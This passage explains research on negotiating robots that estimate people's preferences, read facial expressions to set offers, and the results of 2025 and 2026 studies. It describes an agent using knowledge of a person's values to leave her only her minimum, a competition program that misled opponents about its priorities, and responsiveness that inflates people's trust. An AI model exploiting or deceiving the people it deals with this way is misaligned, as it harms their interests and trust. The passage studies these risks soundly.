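The robot has to estimate the person's preferences from only a few offers, because most negotiations between people and automated agents end in fewer than 20 rounds. *An Adaptive Emotion-Aware Strategy for Human-Agent Negotiation* (Keskin, Çakan and Aydoğan, 2025) compared three ways of making the estimate. The best method's scores had a rank correlation of 0.82 with people's real preferences, while the other two methods' scores had correlations of about 0.56.

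With this estimate, the program can classify each new offer by comparing it with the person's last one. An offer is a concession if the person gives up something and the robot gains, and a selfish move if the reverse happens. The program also tracks how often the person changes their type of move after the robot changes its own. The researchers call this awareness, and it is a rough measure of how responsive the person is.

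Before each offer, the robot calculates how good a deal to ask for by combining two targets. The first depends on time and, with the researchers' example settings, falls from 0.9 at the start to 0.4 at the deadline. The second imitates the person's behavior, falling when she concedes. The weight on the time-based target is the square of the fraction of time used, so it is 25% at the halfway point and 81% when 90% of the time has gone.

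For example, suppose that at half-time the clock's part stands at 0.675. The robot's last offer was worth 0.80 to it, and the person's recent offers have become 0.10 better for it. At this point, the program returns three-quarters of her concession, which brings the imitating part to 0.725. The robot then aims for

0.25 × 0.675 + 0.75 × 0.725 ≈ 0.71

The 2025 version also reads the person's face through a camera. If she looks pleased with an offer, the program raises its target, which makes its next offer worse for her. If she looks sad or angry, it lowers the target. The more responsive she has been, the more weight the program gives her expression and the less it imitates her offers. This weighting also makes it harder to win concessions by faking a scowl. With an awareness of 0.5 and a moderate expression (±0.2 on the program's scale), the target in the example becomes about 0.76 if she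 looks pleased and 0.69 if she looks unhappy.

### Who gains from a robot that reads people?

*Would you imagine yourself negotiating with a robot, Jennifer?* found that a negotiating robot did better when it imitated the person's bidding than when it based its concessions on how much time had passed. Keskin, Akay and colleagues, in *You Look Nice, but I Am Here to Negotiate*, compared Nao with two other humanoid robots and found that appearance changed people's attitudes to the robot but not the negotiation scores.

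Reading faces also helped in the 2025 study, which had 28 participants. The robot that read faces scored higher itself, achieved a higher combined score and reached agreement sooner than one that used only the clock and imitation. Participants were no less satisfied.

The 2026 study compared a fixed program for reading faces with one that adapted to each participant, and all 66 participants bargained with both. With the adaptive program, the robot's average score rose from 0.73 to 0.75 (p = 0.017), while the participants' average fell from 0.76 to 0.75, a difference that could be due to chance. Concessions rose from 28% to 37% of participants' moves, but the researchers couldn't link them to the robot's gain. In each person's first negotiation alone, the benefits were smaller and might have been zero.

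Participants also rated the adaptive robot as modelling their preferences more accurately (3.65 out of 5, compared with 3.33 for the other version), although both versions estimated preferences by the same method. Keskin and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which a robot that responds to people's expressions also seems better at other things. If so, responsiveness can mislead people about how well a robot understands them, and may not lead to well-founded trust by itself.

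The same knowledge of a person's values that makes a trade possible also lets the robot keep all of the gain. Suppose the partners in the two-item example can divide the items. If the robot learns that the person values the first item at 8 and would settle for the 5 she gets from halving both items, it can demand the whole second item and three-eighths of the first. She is left with exactly 5, and the robot gets 7 + 3 × 3/8, or about 8.1.

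Both people and machines can therefore gain by hiding their priorities. LyingAgent, an entrant in a competition for negotiating programs, misled its opponents about its priorities. If both sides hide what matters to them, they may split the items in half and miss out on the 8 and 7 they could have had.

Whether a person should reveal her priorities depends on what the robot will do with them. Researchers could test whether people take this into account by giving the hospital schedulers a partner that makes offers. One version would share the gains from each trade and another would keep as much as it could, but both would respond quickly and politely. Before each round, participants would predict the partner's next offer and choose how much to tell it about their needs. If they learned to be open with the first version and guarded with the second, this would suggest that their trust depends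 on the partner's aims as well as its speed and politeness.
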